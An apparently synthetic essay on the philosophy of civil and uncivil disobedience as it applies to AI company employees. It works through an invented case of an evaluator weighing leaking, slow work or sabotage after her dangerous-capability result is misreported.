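# Uncivil Disobedience and Covert Resistance by AI Company Employees

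## Civil disobedience, uncivil disobedience and covert acts by employees

Civil disobedience is principled lawbreaking that a person does openly, without violence and ready to accept the legal consequences. The standard example is Rosa Parks's refusal in 1955 to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama. Uncivil disobedience is principled lawbreaking in which the person acts in secret, evades arrest, uses violence or gives offence. Liberal political philosophers have mostly held that only civil disobedience can be right in a reasonably just society, but the more recent philosophers Candice Delmas, Ten-Herng Lai and Jason Brennan argue that uncivil disobedience can sometimes be right too.

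The disagreement matters in practice for people who work at AI companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the dangers of the technology they were building. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that whistleblower laws, which mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, gave little help against dangers that were not yet illegal. An employee in that position might consider acting in secret. However, Delmas, Lai and Brennan wrote mainly about citizens and states, so applying their arguments to AI company employees is an inference.

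### The Bedau and Rawls definition

Most later writers start from a definition of civil disobedience that the American philosopher Hugo Bedau proposed in 1961 and John Rawls adopted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from that book, Rawls defines it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", normally done to change a law or government policy.

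"Contrary to law" excludes legal protest and cases where someone breaks a statute only to get a court ruling on it. Rawls's disobedient would carry on even if the judges upheld the statute. Disobedience is direct when the protester breaks the law she opposes, as Rosa Parks did, and indirect when she breaks a different one, such as by trespassing in a government building to oppose a war. "Conscientious" means deliberate and sincere. "Political" means that the protester addresses the majority and appeals to principles of justice that citizens share, rather than to religion or private morality.

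Rawls also includes a willingness to accept the legal consequences. Together with openness and nonviolence, this willingness expresses what he calls fidelity to law, which means respecting the legal system as a whole while breaking one part of it.

Rawls meant his definition of civil disobedience to apply to people who accept the constitution of a nearly just democracy. He says in a note that he does not claim this is the only form of dissent ever justified in a democratic state. Showing that an act falls outside the definition therefore does not show that it is wrong.

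### Five senses of publicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* distinguishes several meanings of "public." The act may be visible to other people. The agent may act without a mask or pseudonym. She may warn the authorities in advance. She may take responsibility afterwards, saying that she did it and why. Finally, she may appeal to publicly shared principles of justice. This last meaning concerns her reasons rather than her visibility, so a masked person could satisfy it.

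Real cases show that protesters can hide their identities without hiding the act itself. In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic compare two episodes of digital protest. Members of the hacker group Anonymous flooded PayPal's website with traffic after the company refused service to WikiLeaks. Anyone could see the attack, but the attackers hid their names. The activist Aaron Swartz hid both himself and the act when he downloaded more than 4.8 million research articles through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Edyvane and Kulenovic also describe a reverse pattern, taken from the philosopher Brian Smart, in which activists free laboratory animals in a secret raid and later admit to it in public.

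Bedau and Rawls require openness, a named agent, advance warning and responsibility because they see civil disobedience as a form of public address. Later writers have defended advance warning the least, since anti-nuclear activists who announce that they will trespass on a military base will find the police at the gate. Kent Greenawalt, Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman require only that the agent take responsibility afterwards. By their test, Edward Snowden was a civil disobedient, because he secretly copied classified files on the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency but then came forward under his own name. Delmas keeps the requirements of openness and naming, and so classes covert acts as uncivil, but leaves open whether they are justified. Much of the dispute over Snowden's "civility" is about which of these requirements to keep. On the standard liberal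 account, a covert leak is uncivil even if the leaker later takes responsibility.

### Four versions of non-evasion

The demand that disobedients accept the legal consequences can also be interpreted more or less strictly. In the mildest version, the agent must submit to arrest and prosecution. Stricter versions add that she must plead guilty, not defend herself against the charge, or not complain about the sentence. Delmas argues that non-evasion requires only submission to arrest and prosecution, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

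Rawls's demand that civil disobedients accept punishment is less strict than its reputation suggests. He allows them to contest the charge in court, and he holds that they undergo punishment out of fidelity to law and need not agree that they deserve it. Others want to loosen the demand further. Piero Moraro recommends pleading not guilty, since a guilty plea concedes the state's description of the act as a public wrong. Howard Zinn rejected even submission to arrest, arguing that if the disobedience was right, the state should not punish it.

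### Uncivil disobedience and conscientious evasion

*Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* (Lai 2019) uses the term "uncivil disobedience" for any illegal political act that fails to meet even a generous standard of civility. Lai's examples include government whistleblowing, politically motivated hacking, sabotage of machinery that damages the environment, and violence in protests. Jennet Kirkpatrick had earlier used the term only for violent political action, such as an abolitionist crowd's attempt in 1854 to free the fugitive slave Anthony Burns, in which a guard died. Lai's broader usage also covers acts that harm nobody.

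Uncivil disobedience includes leaks, riots, graffiti and animal rescue, which have nothing in common except that each lacks a mark of civility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore insists that each type needs its own assessment. Only some of these acts carry a message. A leak tells the public something, but an activist who drives metal spikes into trees mainly wants to stop the logging and would be content if nobody ever discussed it. Delmas calls all deliberate lawbreaking against injustice, civil or uncivil, "principled disobedience", and her defence of the uncivil kind depends on considering each type separately.

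Sabotage is hard to place in this scheme because writers disagree about whether destroying property is violence. Bedau counted deliberate destruction of property as violence, along with danger to life and limb, so by his definition a saboteur is violent even if no one could get hurt. Some later writers treat property damage as a separate category, neither violent nor nonviolent. Lai uses the word "violence" as broadly as Bedau but weighs damage to property and harm to people separately.

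Conscientious objection is closely related to civil disobedience. Rawls calls it "conscientious refusal" and defines it as noncompliance with a more or less direct legal order, as when a pacifist declines military service or a Jehovah's Witness declines to salute the flag. The objector does not try to persuade the majority, and her reasons may be purely religious. Bedau unkindly described her primary purpose as "personal hand-washing". The authorities normally know about a refusal. Where the objector can hide it, Rawls calls it conscientious evasion, and his example is covert violation of the fugitive slave laws. A conscript who disappears before his induction date instead of telling the draft board that he will not fight is also an evader.

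Brownlee thinks that acting in secret casts doubt on an objector's sincerity. Openness seems a better test of sincerity for a conscript than for a farmer who hid runaway slaves, since the farmer could hardly have helped them openly.

### What an employee can do in secret

In a workplace, covert resistance is action against an employer's conduct that the employee hides from the employer, whether or not it breaks the law. The anthropologist James Scott studied covert resistance among powerless people generally, which takes forms that, in a phrase Edyvane and Kulenovic quote, "dare not speak in their own name". Four covert acts matter most for the staff of an AI company, and US law treats them very differently.

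**An anonymous report to a regulator** is normally lawful. Under California's Labor Code, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, if employees have reasonable cause to believe that something violates the law, employers may not stop them from telling certain bodies or retaliate against them for doing so. Federal trade-secret law also exempts disclosures made in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation.

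SB 53, California's statute on the most powerful AI models, gives employees more to report. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to a summary by the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026), requires a public report with each model release. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports such a statement to the state's Attorney General is protected from retaliation. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents may also report some dangers that break no law, but only if a single incident could cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. These protections do not cover contractors. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the act does not require outside authorities to keep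 a whistleblower's name confidential.

A report can also be lawful but unprotected. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, there is no single federal whistleblower law, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. Someone who warns an agency about a dangerous but legal practice usually commits no offence but may still lose her job for it.

**An anonymous leak to the press** normally breaches a contract, since confidentiality agreements are common at AI companies. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even where danger is imminent. The company can sue for breach and, if the documents contain trade secrets, for misappropriation. It may also be able to put pressure on employees without going to court. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which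 backed down after press coverage.

Whether a leak is also a crime depends on what the leaker takes, how she gets it and for whose benefit. Telling a reporter what was said in a meeting is seldom a crime, but breaking into systems and copying files often is. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz with wire fraud and eleven violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which together carried up to 35 years in prison, although he took only journal articles.

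**Deliberate slow work** is rarely a crime. It ordinarily breaches the employee's contract, and the usual sanction is dismissal. American labour law does not protect slowdowns the way it protects strikes. If the employee falsifies records to hide the delay, she may come close to committing fraud.

**Sabotage** is deliberate damage to the employer's work, data or systems. It is normally a crime, and the employer can also sue the saboteur for the loss. The line between sabotage and deliberately slow work is not sharp. An engineer who knowingly hands in defective work has done more than work slowly, even if she has destroyed nothing.

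This sorting determines which acts the philosophical debate covers. Civil and uncivil disobedience both require a breach of law, so an anonymous act that breaks no law is neither. A lawful report to a regulator therefore needs no theory of justified lawbreaking. Breach of contract is harder to place. The literature is concerned with offences such as trespass, which the state punishes, whereas a company that wins a contract claim collects damages. On a strict reading, most slow work and some leaking count only as disloyalty to an employer. For such acts, non-evasion would have to mean something like being willing to be identified, dismissed and sued, which extends the idea further than Rawls did.

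### An invented case: the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator is employed in California by an AI developer large enough to fall under SB 53. She tests new models for dangerous abilities before release. One model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, a result above the limit at which the company's published safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine days before release, she reads the draft public report and finds her result described as below the limit. Her manager tells her the matter is settled. She cannot tell whether someone falsified the result, made a mistake, or relied on later tests she has not seen.

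She could use the internal channel or write to the Attorney General, but she has worries about both. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports employees at AI companies, warns in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that evaluators routinely raise concerns as part of their job, so an employer may argue that they were only doing their work and deny them whistleblower protection. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who sent an anonymous internal report, and only four people have seen her original result.

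So she considers three other options. She could send the test results to a journalist anonymously. She could delay the release by working slowly on the remaining tests, which the company wants finished first, while appearing merely careful. Or she could tamper with the company's systems so that the release fails.

By leaking, the evaluator would at least address the public, and she could appeal to a principle that most people share, that companies should not mislead them about mortal danger. If the leak broke the law, it would be uncivil on the standard account, though Brownlee and Scheuerman could call it civil if she later came forward. Working slowly would communicate nothing to anyone. It looks a little like conscientious evasion, except that an evader wants to avoid taking part in a wrong and the evaluator wants to delay the release. Tampering would be a covert crime, and a violent one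 by Bedau's definition.

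## The liberal case for acting openly and accepting punishment

Liberal philosophers have given several reasons why someone like the evaluator should not hide what she does. The reasons are largely independent, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest.

The liberal case starts from what Rawls calls a conflict of duties. Citizens of a nearly just democracy have a duty to comply with the laws a majority enacts, partly because, up to a point, having a settled law matters more than having the right one. But they also have a right to defend their liberties and a duty to oppose injustice. Rawls in effect answers that a citizen may break the law if she does so in a way that still treats the majority as people she can persuade.

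### Disobedience as a message

Rawls compares civil disobedience to addressing the majority publicly to urge it to reconsider. Hugo Bedau (1991), in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, also argues for openness, based on what the lawbreaking is meant to achieve. He observes that secrecy works well for people who only want to avoid complying with a law, such as those who aided Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. But someone who wants to change a law by appealing to the public's conscience needs the public to know that she broke it. Bedau admits that Henry David Thoreau, whose essay gave the practice its name, doesn't fit this account well. Thoreau evaded his poll tax for several years and apparently made no effort to tell anyone.

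In a chapter of Bedau's anthology, Brian Smart makes the argument more precise by using Paul Grice's account of meaning. On that account, a person communicates only if she intends to produce a belief or response in an audience and also intends the audience to recognise that intention. A man who plants someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he is not telling the detective anything, because the trick fails if the detective recognises his intention. Smart then imagines an activist who illegally obtains proof of a public danger and leaves it where people will find it, without letting them know that anyone meant them to. Smart concludes that this is not civil disobedience, because civil disobedience is a form of protest and so needs an audience, and the activist has not addressed anyone.

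Communication in this sense requires less openness than Rawls demanded, and it does not generally require advance warning. Smart objects to advance warning because it lets the authorities stop the act, as with the anti-nuclear trespassers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same objection from Ronald Dworkin. Smart adds that a public declaration afterwards is enough for people to understand the act. In *Expert Report*, written for the trial of two climate activists in British Columbia, Brownlee (2023) agrees, except that she thinks protesters who will get in the way of emergency services should warn those services, to protect third parties rather than to communicate a message.

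Communication does not strictly require a name either. An anonymous leaker who encloses a statement of her reasons satisfies both of Grice's conditions. A name mainly lets readers respond, by asking the leaker what she left out, how she knows, and what she stands to gain. The argument from communication therefore rules out sabotage that passes for an accident, but it gives only a moderate reason to prefer a signed leak to an unsigned one.

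### Accepting punishment as proof of sincerity

Anyone who breaks the law for money or spite can claim afterwards to have acted from conscience. Rawls thinks that complete openness and nonviolence "give bond of one's sincerity", much as a person might put down money she will forfeit if she breaks her word. He can imagine very honest people making a legal system work in which conscientious belief is a defence, but he expects that such a system would be unstable in any real society. So people who disobey the law on grounds of conscience have to show their sincerity by accepting a punishment that an opportunist would not accept.

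Accepting punishment also affects the person who breaks the law. Rawls remarks that it is hard to be sure of one's own conscientiousness, and Kent Greenawalt, in another chapter of Bedau's anthology, says that someone who asks herself whether she is willing to be punished will think harder about whether the cause is worth it. Martin Luther King thought that accepting punishment affects opponents too. In a passage quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that a person who accepts a punishment he does not deserve wields "a powerful and just weapon". Peter Singer's explanation is that the majority may discover that something it hardly cares about matters a great deal to the protesters.

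Smart doubts that accepting punishment is the only evidence of sincerity. Suppose a man publicly breaks his country's law against cannabis, evades the police and seeks asylum abroad. From there he attacks the law in articles and filmed interviews, and he refuses to return until the government grants an amnesty. Smart sees no reason to think him dishonest just because he will not go to prison for breaking a law he considers repressive.

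This seems right, but it matters that Smart's exile uses his own name and gives up his home. He has suffered for his act, though not through the punishment the state had set. Someone who stays anonymous for good may also have taken a frightening risk, and tested her resolve by taking it, but the public can't see that. Sincerity also matters more for some acts than others. Readers can assess authentic documents without knowing the leaker's motives, but if she releases only her own account of what happened, much depends on her honesty.

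### Fidelity to law

King's *Letter from a Birmingham Jail* (1963) contains the best-known statement of the idea that a lawbreaker can respect the law. King wrote it in reply to eight clergymen who had criticised his campaign. He did not advocate evading or defying the law as "the rabid segregationist" did, which he said would lead to anarchy. He argued that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. If he stays in jail to arouse the conscience of the community, he is "expressing the very highest respect for law". Rawls cites the letter as stating a view similar to his own.

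David Lyons argued in 1998 that theorists had drawn the wrong lesson from Thoreau, Gandhi and King. Thoreau lived in a country that permitted slavery, Gandhi under British colonial rule, and King under the segregation laws of the American South. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyons held that there can be no moral presumption in favour of obeying the law in such regimes, so resisting them needs no special justification. Going to jail also does not show that a resister endorses the legal system, since Gandhi went willingly and felt no fidelity towards the colonial one. Brownlee adds that if civil disobedience by definition required fidelity to the legal system, Gandhi, and perhaps Nelson Mandela, would not count as civil disobedients, because their aims were revolutionary.

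King is a harder case for Lyons than Gandhi. One of his complaints in the letter was that officials used an ordinance requiring parade permits to preserve segregation and deny citizens their First Amendment rights. He did not object to requiring permits in itself. He was appealing to the country's constitution against a local abuse of power, which is compatible with rejecting segregation law completely but is also a form of fidelity to law.

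Lyons's objection is weaker against Rawls than against people who apply his theory to every society. Rawls restricted the theory to nearly just societies, and said that in a corrupt system a militant may have good reason to evade the penalty, since accepting it would imply that the constitution was legitimate. So accepting punishment expresses fidelity to law only where the legal system deserves it, and elsewhere it is a tactic. Brownlee comes close to agreeing. She rejects fidelity as part of the definition of civil disobedience, but calls it a credible condition for defending an act of disobedience in a functioning liberal democracy.

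The political theorist William Scheuerman wants civil disobedience to keep a stronger link with law. In *Civil Disobedience* (2018), reviewed in *Scheuerman, William E.: Civil Disobedience* (Fatfat 2020), he argues that critics have misread fidelity to law as uncritical acceptance of the existing order. He values it because citizens of a modern society disagree deeply about morality. A protester who appeals only to her conscience gives people who don't share her convictions little basis for judging her claim. If she appeals to legal and constitutional principles, her fellow citizens can assess the claim by standards they share. She can make that appeal in a courtroom or from exile, but it would be difficult to make while staying silent.

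### Answering to the majority

A minority that loses a vote and then breaks the law is putting its own judgement above everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some writers regard this as a kind of political "blackmail". The complaint applies to both open and secret disobedience, but most of the answer to it depends on acting openly.

According to *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law* (Pizzato, 2018), David Lefkowitz starts from the premise that people can protect one another's basic rights only by acting together, through institutions such as a legal system, and that they will disagree about how to do it. Democracy gives each person's judgement equal weight, and someone who gives her own judgement more weight than other people's denies that they are her moral equals. Lefkowitz nevertheless defends a right to "public disobedience" in a liberal democracy.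 He argues that every debate has to end at some point so that the state can act, and that the losing side might have won with more time or money. Suitably restrained disobedience lets the losers continue the debate after the vote.

This defence works only if the disobedience contributes to a debate. A clerk who deliberately loses the files of people the government intends to deport changes the outcome without adding anything to the argument. Citizens who voted for the policy cannot answer her or reverse what she did, because they do not know about it. She may still be right if the deportations are wicked enough, but she has taken a decision away from everyone else.

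Pizzato thinks Lefkowitz shows that public disobedience is useful to democratic debate, but not why that usefulness overrides the duty to obey the law. If Pizzato is right, acting openly removes one objection to breaking the law but doesn't justify breaking it.

Rawls also argues that each person must decide for herself whether disobedience is justified, and is then accountable for what she does. He compares this with science, where people judge theories by evidence and shared principles, and the lack of a final authority does not produce chaos. Rawls does not use the comparison against secrecy, but it provides a fairly strong argument against it, because scientists can correct one another's mistakes only when they publish their work. Someone who never discloses her disobedience judges for herself without facing the correction that makes this freedom tolerable.

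Of all the liberal arguments, this one seems to me the strongest against acts that stay secret for good.

This argument is much weaker against an act that the agent soon discloses, since the majority can then respond. It also assumes that the disobedient person is overriding a democratic decision, but voters who never knew the facts have not yet made one.

### Imitation and disorder

King's remark about segregationists raises another worry, that a rule allowing sincere people to evade the law would allow it to sincere people of every persuasion. Greenawalt argues that accepting punishment limits the damage. Anyone tempted to copy the lawbreaker can see that they should do so only if they too think the cause is worth a serious penalty. Accepting punishment is also fairer, because the lawbreaker gains no advantage over people who obeyed. And the people she harmed or inconvenienced will be less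 resentful and insecure if they see that she suffers more than they did.

The liberal writers offer little evidence about how much disorder this prevents. Rawls assumes that, beyond some level, disobedience would break down respect for law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one might doubt whether civil disobedience leads others to break the law, and whether it would always be bad if it did.

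If a secret act is never discovered, nobody can imitate it. But secret acts often come to light, and a successful one then shows other people that they can break the law for a cause and escape punishment.

### Whether the state should punish justified disobedience

Convicting someone who was right to break the law condemns a person who doesn't deserve it. Brownlee takes this problem seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she bases a moral right to civil disobedience on a right to object out of sincere conviction, and proposes that courts recognise two defences. One would excuse people who acted on deep and sincere beliefs. The other would justify reasonable and limited lawbreaking in response to threats to basic human needs.

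Scheuerman, in Fatfat's account, objects that a moral right not to be punished gives morality too much weight and law too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Greenawalt's practical worry that officials who try to excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse the unjustified kind, and that even when they judge correctly, other people may draw the wrong conclusion from their leniency.

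The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Rawls himself says that courts should reduce the sentences of civil disobedients and sometimes suspend them. Dworkin also favours leniency. He denies that disobedients have a duty to accept punishment, but thinks that accepting it is often good strategy. Under Brownlee's proposals, police would still arrest disobedients and prosecutors would still charge them, but the disobedients could explain themselves in court. Brownlee bases the legal excuse she proposes for them partly on their willingness "to be seen and to bear the risks" of their convictions.

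Greenawalt distinguishes two meanings of "accepting punishment." A disobedient may put herself where the authorities can punish her, or she may also agree that punishment would be appropriate. Brownlee's criticism is a good reason to drop the demand for agreement, but it does not show that hiding is generally permissible.

A trial can also help the disobedient's cause. Brownlee cites Henry Morgentaler, a Canadian doctor who broke the Criminal Code by providing abortions in the 1970s and 1980s and called this civil disobedience. He persuaded three Montreal juries that the procedure was medically necessary. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in a later case, and abortion was no longer a crime. If he had worked in secret, he might have helped his patients, but he could not have put his case to a jury.

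### Rawls's three conditions

Openness and acceptance of punishment concern how a person disobeys. Rawls also sets three conditions on when she may disobey, but he calls them presumptions, so they may not hold in unusual cases.

**The injustice must be substantial and clear.** Rawls means serious violations of equal basic liberties and blatant denials of equal opportunity, such as refusing a minority the vote. He sees disobedience as an appeal to the majority, which can respond only if it can see the wrong. Anyone can see that a group is barred from voting, but judging whether a tax system treats the poor fairly depends on economic theory, statistics and hunches. People find it hard to keep self-interest out of such judgements, and harder still to convince others that they have. Rawls also expects that when the basic liberties are secure, ordinary politics will keep other injustices under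 control.

Greenawalt thinks this excludes too much. He describes parents in a neighbourhood where two children have died at a junction without a stop sign. After asking the town for months without success, they consider blocking traffic for an hour. The town's inaction is hardly a grave injustice, yet the protest seems reasonable. He also imagines Wilma, who opposes a nuclear power plant because she thinks officials have made an honest but terrible mistake about the danger, though she doesn't think anyone has acted unjustly. Greenawalt would judge both cases by comparing the size of the disobedience with the injustice or harm at stake, which is more sensible than requiring injustice every time.

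Rawls's condition is also hard to apply to concealed wrongs. His examples are injustices that "may be obvious to all", but a falsified safety report is not obvious to anyone outside the company until an insider reveals it. Read strictly, the condition would forbid the insider to break the law to expose the wrong, and the reason behind the condition cannot support that result.

**Disobedience must be a last resort.** The dissenters must first have made normal political appeals in good faith and failed. They need not have tried every legal method, since a person can always make one more speech. It is enough that past appeals have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. Rawls sets this condition because he thinks people should break the law only when necessary, and Greenawalt adds that they owe it to their fellow citizens to try persuasion first. Rawls waives the condition in extreme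 cases, such as a law that forbids the religion of a weak and defenceless minority.

Joseph Raz, whose work also appears in Bedau's anthology, points out that lawful protest is sometimes more harmful than unlawful protest. A long legal strike in an essential industry may hurt far more people than a brief trespass, so it would be odd to insist on the strike first. This suggests that the condition that protesters try lawful means first should take account of harm as well as legality.

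**Groups with equally good claims must coordinate.** Rawls worries that if many minorities had an equal right to disobey and all used it at once, the disorder might damage a constitution that each has a duty to support. Too many appeals would also leave the public unable to understand any of them. He therefore recommends that the groups form an alliance to regulate the total amount of dissent, though he thinks the problem will seldom arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there may be no time to coordinate, and that one group's refusal to cooperate should not settle whether another may protest. The condition is implausible as a strict requirement but sound as advice to consider what other people in the same position are likely to do. People who act in secret will find that advice especially difficult to follow.

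### Taking responsibility afterwards

Greenawalt, Brownlee and Scheuerman keep much of the liberal case, even though they ask only that the disobedient take responsibility afterwards.

Greenawalt supports this with two examples. In the first, protesters sneak into a draft office, pour blood on the files, and immediately come forward to admit it. The secrecy of the break-in does not affect the quality of their conduct as a whole. In the second, strikers break the law openly but use their economic power to avoid punishment, so they have not submitted to the law. Greenawalt concludes that openness matters mainly because it allows the law to take its course, and a person can still allow that by coming forward afterward.

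Brownlee and Scheuerman count Snowden as civil because he came forward and tried to justify his leaks to the public. Fatfat reports that Scheuerman gives weight to Snowden's repeated appeals to law and the constitution in that justification. However, Snowden left the United States instead of standing trial there, so he meets the relaxed publicity requirement but not the non-evasion requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scheuerman thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to accept punishment when they face very long sentences. That is a fair point about harsh laws, but accepting it means giving up part of the original demand.

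Someone who acts covertly but later admits it still meets most of the requirements of the liberal arguments. The public gets her message and can question her. She risks her freedom or livelihood, which is evidence that she is sincere. Voters and courts can respond to what she did, and would-be imitators can see the consequences she faced.

How much a confession restores depends on how soon it comes. Greenawalt's protesters own up at once, and the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry refers to an acknowledgement "soon after" the act. Until the agent confesses, the authorities may suspect innocent people. A private intention to confess one day also does little to bind her, since nobody else knows of it and she can change her mind. If she waits twenty years, until she can no longer be prosecuted and the officials involved have retired, her confession will do little to make her accountable.

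The liberal arguments for openness count more heavily against disguised sabotage than against permanently anonymous leaking. An anonymous leaker avoids questions and punishment, but the public still receives the information and can decide what to do about it. A saboteur who makes the damage look like a malfunction hides the act as well as her name. This defeats nearly every purpose of openness, because she sends no message, gives no evidence of sincerity and leaves no decision for anyone else to make. The evaluator would meet Greenawalt's test if she leaked her results before the release and came forward a week later. If she never came forward, she would fail it, but she would still have informed the public.

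Even so, Greenawalt does not treat openness as an absolute rule. People who hid fugitive slaves had to act in secret, and surrendering after one escape might have kept them from helping with the next. He thinks freeing people from slavery justifies secret lawbreaking, at least when it is nonviolent. He finds it harder to name an uncontroversial example from a more just society. He offers only that some Americans think certain applications of immigration law are inhumane enough to justify evading it covertly.

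## Delmas's case for uncivil disobedience and her critics

Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, thinks secret lawbreaking is sometimes justified even in today's democracies. Greenawalt had found it hard to name an uncontroversial case in a fairly just society. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Delmas argues that people have a moral duty to resist injustice, and that fulfilling it sometimes requires breaking the law in secret, evading arrest or giving offence. She bases this conclusion on premises that defenders of obedience already accept.

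### From obeying the law to resisting injustice

Philosophers usually derive the duty to obey the law from a more basic duty, such as a duty to treat fellow citizens fairly. Delmas considers the four leading candidates: the natural duty of justice, fairness, the Samaritan duty to rescue people in danger, and the obligations of belonging to a political community. She argues, in roughly the same way for each, that the basic duty is a reason to obey the law only because obedience is normally a good way to fulfil it. Where a law or institution is unjust, obeying may fail to fulfil the basic duty, or even violate it, while resisting would fulfil it. So anyone who accepts the basic duty as a reason to obey just laws should also accept it as a reason to resist injustice. Since none of the four duties requires people to act openly, each can support a hidden act when an open one would fail.

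Delmas uses "injustice" for unjust laws, deliberate harm by individuals, and the unintended but unjust results of social structures. Her idea of resistance is equally broad and includes acts that are legal or illegal, visible or covert, and acts that target private bodies such as corporations. An act can count as resistance without being right. In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christopher Finlay quotes a passage in which she counts strikes, slowdowns and boycotts as resistance.

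The duty to resist is a pro tanto duty, which means it has weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it. It is also an imperfect duty, so each person has some choice about when and how to act on it. Delmas does not ask for heroic self-sacrifice, but she rules out doing nothing, since that helps keep an unjust arrangement going. Much of what she recommends is lawful, such as learning how an injustice works, donating money or joining a strike. She also thinks people should report wrongdoing they witness, "sometimes even when we are legally prohibited from doing so".

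Rawls limited his theory to nearly just societies. Delmas leaves open which societies are legitimate because she wants to persuade readers who think their own society is legitimate. In *All About Incivility*, an interview with the Northeastern University Political Review, she said that she herself finds it implausible to call the United States just and legitimate.

### The four grounds

**The natural duty of justice** requires everyone to support just institutions and to improve them where possible, whether or not they agreed to do so. Delmas argues that when institutions do wrong, people support justice by correcting them. In Finlay's summary, the wrongs that may call for uncivil methods include mistreatment of immigrants, the exclusion of issues from public debate, official misconduct, and secrecy about matters the public needs to know. Delmas's example of a response to such secrecy is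 Snowden's leak. According to Sevel's (2022) review of her book, *A Duty to Resist*, she also thinks the people who released the Panama Papers were doing their duty of justice. Those papers came from a private law firm's files, and the leaker used a false name.

**Fairness** is a duty to do one's share in a cooperative arrangement from which one benefits. If everyone else pays taxes and obeys the law, a person who enjoys the results without contributing takes advantage of them. But some arrangements benefit their participants by exploiting or harming other people, and Delmas argues that those participants should stop complying and stop benefiting. Leaving is often too great a sacrifice, however, and it may remove the people best placed to change things. Compensating the victims may be too complicated. So participants should press for radical reform, which may require resistance.

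Delmas uses the example of the Freedom Rides. In May 1961, seven Black and six white activists set out by bus from Washington to break the segregation rules of the American South. Ku Klux Klan members and their allies beat them and firebombed one of the buses. A journalist asked one of the white riders why he thought it was his responsibility to take part, and he replied that it was every American's. Delmas agrees. White Americans benefited from segregation whether they wanted to or not, and under her fairness argument that gave them a duty to fight it. The riders acted openly, so the case supports a duty to disobey but does not show that anyone may disobey in secret.

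**The Samaritan duty** requires people to rescue others from serious danger when they can do so without an unreasonable burden. Some philosophers base obedience on it, because a state rescues everyone from the dangers of lawlessness and each citizen can contribute with little burden by obeying. Delmas points out that a state can also put people in danger. Her example is the Sanctuary movement, whose members illegally give migrants shelter, legal aid and transport. She extends the duty beyond strangers one walks past to anyone whose plight one knows about, including people whom social structures endanger over many years. Greenwood-Reeves (2019), in *Candice Delmas*, a review of the book, asks whether ordinary people could meet such a demand. Delmas's answer is that people expect one another to obey the law even when it is burdensome. She adds that they can share the burden of rescue by acting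 together.

**Political membership** creates obligations, as family and friendship do. Drawing on Ronald Dworkin, Delmas argues that members of a political community owe one another respect for their equal dignity. When the community denies some members that dignity, loyalty to it requires the others to resist, and the victims themselves may have a duty to assert their dignity. Finlay notes that one of her examples is Bobby Sands, the Irish republican prisoner who led a 1981 hunger strike in which he and nine others died. The strike followed Britain's withdrawal of privileges that had set prisoners like him apart from ordinary criminals.

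Of the four arguments, the one from the Samaritan duty supports secrecy most directly, since openness could cause a rescue to fail. The argument from membership supports it least, because a person who wants to assert her dignity usually needs someone to notice.

### How much the four grounds establish

Sevel objects that Delmas never makes clear how her duty to resist relates to the four standard arguments for obeying the law. Delmas sometimes seems to think that those arguments imply the duty. Elsewhere she calls it a "friendly extension" of them, which might mean only that people can accept both without contradiction. Sevel thinks the difference is enormous, because it would be astonishing if all four arguments implied a duty to riot in the right circumstances, but unsurprising if someone who believes in obeying the law could consistently approve of some resistance.

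A reading between these two fits her argument better. If obedience matters because it protects people or supports just institutions, the same concern is a reason to disobey when disobedience would do more to protect or support them. This goes beyond mere consistency, but it is still only one reason among several, and others may defeat it, including the reasons for openness in the last section. On this reading, Delmas shows that there can be an important reason for secret lawbreaking, but each case for it still has to overcome the objections.

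Greenwood-Reeves raises a deeper difficulty by comparing Delmas with Joseph Raz. In Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A legitimate directive replaces those reasons, even when it is mistaken. For example, a driver should stop at a red light without working out whether stopping is safest. If the law replaces the basic duties in this way, a citizen may not appeal to them whenever she thinks the law is mistaken.

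Raz's theory poses little challenge to Delmas's clearest cases. Following the fugitive slave laws did not help anyone respect human beings better, so those laws had no authority on Raz's own test. The theory is a more serious challenge when a public body has information or expertise that a citizen lacks. The citizen would then need a reason to trust her own judgement over the official one, and her commitment to justice or rescue cannot provide that reason.

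### Why some acts have to be secret

The liberal case for openness assumes that a disobedient is trying to persuade her fellow citizens. Delmas replies that many disobedients are not trying to persuade anyone. Families who hid runaway slaves wanted to protect particular people from slave-catchers. People who shelter migrants have a similar aim. In the NUPR interview, Delmas says that they necessarily work covertly and without seeking punishment.

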